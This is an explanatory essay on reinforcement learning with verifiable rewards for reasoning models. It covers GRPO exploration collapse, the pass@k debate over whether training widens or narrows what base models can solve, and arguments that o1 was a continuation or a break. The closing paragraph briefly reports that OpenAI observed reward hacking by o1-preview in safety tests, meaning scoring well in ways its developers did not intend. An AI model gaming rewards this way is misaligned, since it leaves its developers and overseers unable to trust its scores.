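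Very small sets of examples can also have large effects. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with long solutions, and the result beat o1-preview on AIME 2024. *LIMO* (2025) did similarly well with about 800. A thousand solutions can't teach much mathematics, so most of it must have been in Qwen already, and the fine-tuning mainly taught the model to reason at length. The first stage of R1's training had a similar effect on DeepSeek's base model. GPT-J in 2022 would have had much less knowledge to draw on. But the long solutions used in *s1* and *LIMO* came from existing reasoning models, so these experiments don't show that anyone could have made o1 with so little training in 2024.

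### Why long training runs stall

A strong base model doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that performance under ordinary GRPO plateaued and then collapsed as the model's outputs became less varied. The tokens it lost included "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which base models sometimes write and which can start a new line of reasoning. When an attempt containing one of these words fails, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the attempt. Over time, the model stops using these words except where it is already almost certain to.

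Rewarding randomness sped up the collapse and made words such as "cost" and "fine" more likely in places where they made no sense. Huang and colleagues therefore protected only unlikely tokens that remained plausible. Their method ignores any token with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely one. If the top token has a probability of 60%, the cutoff is 1.2%, so the method keeps "wait" at 2% but ignores "cost" at 0.1%. It then adds a penalty when a failed attempt would push the probability of one of the remaining rare tokens toward zero.

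With this change, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 GPU-hours. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above the best earlier method. The stability matters more here than this modest gain, because a run that collapses early can't benefit from more compute.

Making more attempts per problem during training doesn't reliably raise accuracy. A solution that the model writes with probability p takes an average of 1/p attempts to find. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of attempts in GRPO from 8 to 16 and then 32, average accuracy rose from 45.4% to 47.0% and then 48.7%, but with 64 attempts it fell to 45.1%. The model had to find rare solutions while training kept raising the probability of its common ones.

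### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use what it already knows, a base model with enough attempts should solve the same problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base or instruction-tuned models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both up to 1,024 attempts.

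The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and then usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

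Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training raises the rate to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model and could not go beyond it. On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, though they measured this on only two problems. Six policy-gradient algorithms produced similar results, but a model fine-tuned on R1's solutions beat its base at every number of attempts. Havrilla and colleagues had suspected a similar limit when pass@96 barely differed between their methods.

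### How much of this is luck

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer without solving the problem. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a 0.1% chance of being right, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 23% after 256 guesses and 64% after 1,024. A model's guesses are usually better than blind, and if it can narrow the answer enough to guess right 1% of the time, it will almost certainly count as having solved the problem after 1,024 attempts.

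To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that a model had answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. Luck evidently doesn't explain most of these successes. But the AIME sample is very small, and we can't infer from one sound solution how many of the other correct answers were lucky. Luck is a less likely explanation for the programming results, since guesswork almost never produces a program that passes every test.

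Wen and colleagues (2026) proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Cheng and colleagues report that this can change which model scores higher. This rule should exclude answers that are right by luck, but it replaces an answer key with a judge of reasoning, which can make mistakes.

### Longer training and harder problems

The main reply to Yue and colleagues was that the models they tested had not been trained for long enough. *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, it found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. But longer training can't be a complete answer, because it also makes a model's outputs less varied.

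*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* shows diversity collapse in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight went to problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts.

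This is because most of what training does can't raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise the score, but may reduce the variety in the model's answers that it needs to solve other problems. In the study, training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even with ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it eventually lost the ability to solve a larger number.

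Some of those gains may be due to chance. A model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 46% of the time, so the problem can look impossible in one test and solvable in the next with no training in between. The same doubt applies to results on the hardest synthetic inequalities in Polu and colleagues' experiment.

Cheng and colleagues found a clearer case in BoxNet, a reasoning task that a Qwen3 base model seldom solved. After training on mathematics, the model solved 9.9% of the problems with one attempt, up from 3.8%, and 51.0% with 1,024 attempts, up from 34.0%. On AIME 2024, the same training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. The direction therefore depends on the task and the training data, and Yue and colleagues' result is common but does not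 always hold.

### The dispute in 2026

Recent work mostly measures how many solvable problems training adds and removes, rather than asking whether it adds or removes them. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. It points out that training is most likely to remove problems the model solves only occasionally, because the success rate can hardly fall on problems it can't solve at all.

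The title of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) implies that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. The BoxNet result shows that a benchmark's average pass@1 and pass@k can both improve, so any such loss must sometimes occur on individual problems or at other values of k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) takes a more moderate view, treating a crossover as a sign that training has moved success from some problems to others rather than as evidence that the base model sets an absolute limit.

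Cheng and colleagues also compared how the models solved problems. They sampled 16 solutions per question from each model on 240 questions and had a language model group them by approach. The trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that the base model had not used on that question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search.

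The base model may still have been able to use those approaches. An approach it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare approaches more common. Their mathematical model assumes a fixed set of approaches, so it shows that new ones aren't needed to explain the results but doesn't rule out that training creates some. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise warns against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

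For people using the model, the answer to this dispute may matter less than it seems. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 80%. The base model already had a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so pass@256 rises by only eight points. But the trained model is usually right on the first attempt, while someone using the base model without an answer key can't tell which of the 256 attempts is right, and a majority vote will probably pick a more common wrong answer.

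Greater reliability also lets a model solve harder problems. If a problem needs two such steps, and success on one doesn't affect the other, the base model solves it once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model solves it 64% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, as in R1-Zero's training, the base model has a 0.16% chance of producing a correct solution to learn from, while the trained model is almost certain to produce one. If a problem needs ten such steps, the chance of solving it in a single attempt is one in 10²⁰ for the base model and 11% for the trained model.

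## Arguments that o1-style training was a continuation or a break

When o1 was released, Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, called it "a new paradigm", as quoted in Interconnects. In his 2026 lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert says the key ideas "aren't new". The two may not disagree, because a new paradigm can mean a new algorithm, a new place to use compute, a new kind of behaviour, or results that earlier trends did not predict.

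### New algorithm or new place to spend compute

The evidence for a new algorithm is thin. At the launch, Jerry Tworek of OpenAI told a reporter that the company had trained o1 with a completely new optimization algorithm and a purpose-built dataset. OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders check this, and the phrase could mean anything from a modified PPO to a method nobody else has seen. The primer that sorted outsiders' guesses about o1 into four groups placed the model firmly within the existing paradigm, since OpenAI had started from a pretrained language model and mainly changed the data and training, not the architecture. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of chain-of-thought prompting. According to Lambert, reasoning models use the same algorithms as reinforcement learning from human feedback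 (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that people prefer, but a fixed check now supplies the reward.

The claim that o1 introduced a new way to use compute is much stronger. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 study of chain-of-thought prompting and later joined OpenAI, defines scaling as moving along a continuous axis and expecting sustained improvement. His *Scaling paradigms for large language models* lists two such axes: predicting the next word, since 2018, and now reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

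Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, made a similar distinction in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that most innovations only make training cheaper. If one doubles efficiency, a developer can get for \$5 million what used to cost \$10 million. But occasionally, he argued, developers start scaling something else, as they did in 2024 with reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Amodei thought companies were spending so little on this stage that going from \$100,000 to \$1 million brought huge gains.

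In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a major new stage of training, added to pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. He also observed that it had used compute that would otherwise have gone to pretraining.

OpenAI also found a better way to use compute on each answer. Brown (2026) points out in *RL for LLMs* that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, and that the gains from majority voting flatten out before 100 samples. Games had shown the value of longer thinking years earlier. Brown told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best human players if it had to move immediately. AlphaGo's tree search suited Go but didn't work for poker, whereas a chain of thought can address any problem that someone can put into words.

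Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in compute per answer is worth about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. By that rule, thinking 100 times as long is worth about 25 times as much pretraining. The essay warns against relying too heavily on such formulas. One reason for caution is that a developer pays for pretraining once but pays for longer thinking on every question.

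### The search that textbooks leave out

At a talk OpenAI hosted in October 2024, OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky called o1 a "revolutionary new paradigm" partly because it corrected itself and switched strategies. He said language models had rarely done either before.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) explains why earlier models rarely did so. A textbook solution to an easy algebra problem shows roughly how someone would find the answer, but a solution to a hard problem usually doesn't. The paper's example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 IMO. A line turns around one point in a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that some starting point and line make every point a pivot infinitely often.

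The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced mathematics, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools, such as the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points, and failed. The published solution omits these failed attempts, and its first step, choosing a line with about half the points on each side, seems arbitrary until the reader has seen the rest.

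Xiang and colleagues write the process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a),

where q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the written steps and a is the answer. The z's are the explorations, checks and dead ends that came before the written solution. Text on the web contains plenty of questions, steps and answers but few of the z's, so a model that learns from it will try to write a polished solution from the first line. Xiang and colleagues call the missing part a meta chain of thought and argue that o1 writes it out.

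They cite results on HARP, a set of competition problems, where other models' solutions were about as long as human ones and o1's were longer. o1's lead also grew on harder problems, except over the Llama 3.1 models. These results fit their theory, but a longer solution doesn't necessarily involve search. The backtracking in o1's published samples is more direct evidence of search.

The training may have used existing methods even if the behaviour was new. Xiang and colleagues propose to produce the behaviour by fine-tuning on written-out searches and then applying reinforcement learning, and one of the methods they discuss extends STaR. R1-Zero, which appeared the same month, developed some of this behaviour without the fine-tuning.

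### How far o1 departed from the trend

The size of the jump depends on the test. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page compares the early version of o1 with models released a few months earlier. The first row shows an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 128 | 130 | 134 |
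| Practice problems in the style of AIME | 6% | 7% | 31% |
| Hardest level of MATH | 51% | 52% | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49% | 54% | 50% |

o1-preview was a clear break in mathematics, but it led Claude by only four points on the broad index. The science result is uncertain, since OpenAI reported 73.3% for o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. The full o1 went further in mathematics, scoring eight times as high as GPT-4o on AIME 2024.

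*A Breakthrough for Large Language Models Arrives*, a blog post from the business school IESE the week after the launch, describes performance as rather stable for the year and a half before the jump. Its author had wondered whether scaling had reached a limit.

### The case for continuity

The argument that o1 was a continuation has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Every known component of o1-style training had a precedent.
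2. DeepSeek combined such components in an open recipe, and the result matched o1.
3. Therefore, scale and execution made the difference between the earlier methods and o1.

The first premise is well supported for R1. Every part of R1's training algorithm had a precedent, although nobody had trained with such long outputs. For o1, the premise is mostly an assumption, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training components. If Tworek meant his remark literally, the premise is false for o1.

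The second premise holds best in mathematics, where R1 and o1 scored within a point of each other on AIME 2024. Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, and thought it much less interesting as an innovation than DeepSeek's base model. But unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek already knew from o1 that reinforcement learning on chains of thought could work very well, and from OpenAI's graphs that more training kept helping. Brown told Sequoia Capital that o1 came out of years of research, much of which "didn't actually pan out", and that the path was never clear. R1's quick arrival therefore shows that the step was easy to repeat, but is weak evidence of how hard it was to find.

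The conclusion goes too far, even if both premises are true. Scale alone had done little for Polu and colleagues' weak model in 2022. In the podcast *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown says reasoning models could have come earlier, but that the same approach would have barely helped GPT-2. He compares it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. Lambert likewise says in his lecture that this kind of training seems to have become viable only with base models from about 2024 or later.

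The word "execution" can also cover real discoveries. Hunter Lightman told Sequoia Capital that many of the problems OpenAI solves are engineering problems rather than research problems, but an engineering fix can matter as much as a new algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' study, for example, higher numerical precision in a single layer raised the performance ceiling. A safer conclusion is that published ideas were enough to train a model like o1 once base models were good enough, though someone still had to find a combination that worked and keep the training stable.

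### Objections and replies

Precedents are easy to find once the outcome is known. If o1 had turned out to rely on tree search, historians could have traced it through AlphaZero and GPT-f just as easily.

However, some people pointed to the right family of methods in advance. Reuters' source compared Strawberry to STaR two months before the release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had earlier described combining AlphaGo-type systems with language models. At OpenAI, Giambattista Parascandolo was testing in 2021 the value of having a model think before it answers. He asked GPT-3 for the total weight of 29 bags of potatoes and another 17, at 7 kilograms each, and it answered 46. When he told it to think about the problem, it worked out 203 + 119 = 322.

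These examples show that the general direction was foreseeable, but not the method. AlphaGo-type systems suggest tree search, which DeepSeek later tried and abandoned.

A second difficulty for the continuity argument is that the lineage includes methods R1-Zero did not use, such as step grading, tree search and STaR's hints. A lineage that broad could include almost any successor. Defenders of continuity can answer that all these methods share one loop of sampling, checking and updating, and that R1-Zero kept the loop and dropped the additions, as often happens in incremental research.

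That answers the objection that the lineage is arbitrary, but it doesn't make o1 predictable. A well-informed reader in early 2024 might well have expected progress to come from step grading, which had clearly beaten outcome supervision in OpenAI's own experiments. In a September 2024 post, Lambert listed good process reward models among the things an open copy of o1 would need, and expected such a copy to be harder to make than one of ChatGPT. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained without process reward models.

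Havrilla and colleagues had already published something very close to R1-Zero's recipe, in PPO runs that started from pretrained models. This weakens an argument critics could make, that a recipe can be new even if all its ingredients are old. DeepSeek used GRPO instead of PPO, a far better base model, harder problems, much longer outputs and many more updates. Most of these are changes of degree, which favours continuity.

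No one had published evidence that these changes together would produce long, self-correcting chains of thought. The result seems to have surprised OpenAI too. Brown recalls that the team tried longer thinking "at least as a baseline".

The strongest evidence for a break is that little in the public record pointed to o1. According to a passage on Willison's blog, Karpathy wrote a month before o1 that nobody had convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. Havrilla and colleagues had found that their models hardly explored beyond what they could already produce. Even in January 2025, Hou, Lv and colleagues wrote in *Advancing Language Model Reasoning through Reinforcement Learning and Inference Scaling* that recent attempts had brought "only modest improvements" in complex reasoning.

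Those who see o1 as a continuation reply that a smooth trend looks like a jump to anyone who sees only its ends. Suppose a model starts at 10% on a test and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. The developer sees scores of 10%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 70%, but anyone shown only the first and last sees a jump of 60 points. OpenAI's graph of o1's training shows steady gains of this kind.

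But this helps only people who can see the intermediate results, and only once the method has begun to work. Lightman admits he had little conviction at the start. Brown also thought reasoning models were further off until Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, persuaded him otherwise. The case for continuity is therefore fairly strong for the method but weak for the results, at least as outsiders could have judged them in mid-2024.

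### What each view implies for forecasting

If o1-style training was incremental, forecasters can extend its trend. Reinforcement learning compute grew about tenfold from o1 to o3, and The Decoder reports that Nat McAleese of OpenAI attributed o3's gains to this increase. Epoch AI reasoned that if such jumps continued every few months, reinforcement learning compute would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. By comparison, tenfold growth every four months would be a thousandfold a year.

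Predicting performance from compute is harder. A year after o1's release, Khatri and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning still lacked predictive methods comparable to those for pretraining. So before o1, even someone convinced that its training would continue earlier methods would have had no reliable scaling curve for predicting its performance.

The method's limits may persist as its trend continues. Before o1, Karpathy doubted that anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. In OpenAI's comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Weak base models may also remain a limit. Lambert lists as an open question how far reasoning training can go without better pretraining data. But these limits can shift. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since trained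 models on proofs, which cannot be graded with an answer key alone.

If o1 was a break, another one could arrive with little public warning. Rumours of Q* began about ten months before o1's release, but they didn't reveal how it worked. Wei's list has only two paradigms, too few to estimate how often new ones appear. One candidate for the next is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it is used. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that researchers won't put their full effort into finding a new paradigm until scaling stalls. If that is right, a plateau is weak evidence that progress is ending, as the IESE post illustrates.

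Brown's 2026 slides offer a way to look ahead without settling the question. A task that costs \$1 million with a model today might cost \$100 next year, so spending heavily on a current model shows what will soon be cheap. Brown notes that safety evaluations typically spend less than \$100, while a determined state could spend \$10 million, or 100,000 times as much. Even expensive tests can't anticipate a new training method, and the only sure way to learn what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month.

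Neither view is enough to predict how capable or dangerous later systems will be. Small steps can add up to a large change. By Brown's account, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's IMO model for hours, and systems built around models in 2026 work for days or weeks. A model that can work for weeks could do far more good or harm than one that works for seconds, even if no single step between them was a break. A break may also be limited to a few areas, as o1-preview's scores suggest.

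The same change in training can also reduce one risk and increase another. o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful requests, including attempts to bypass its safety training, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI observed reward hacking in its safety tests of the new model, in which a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend.
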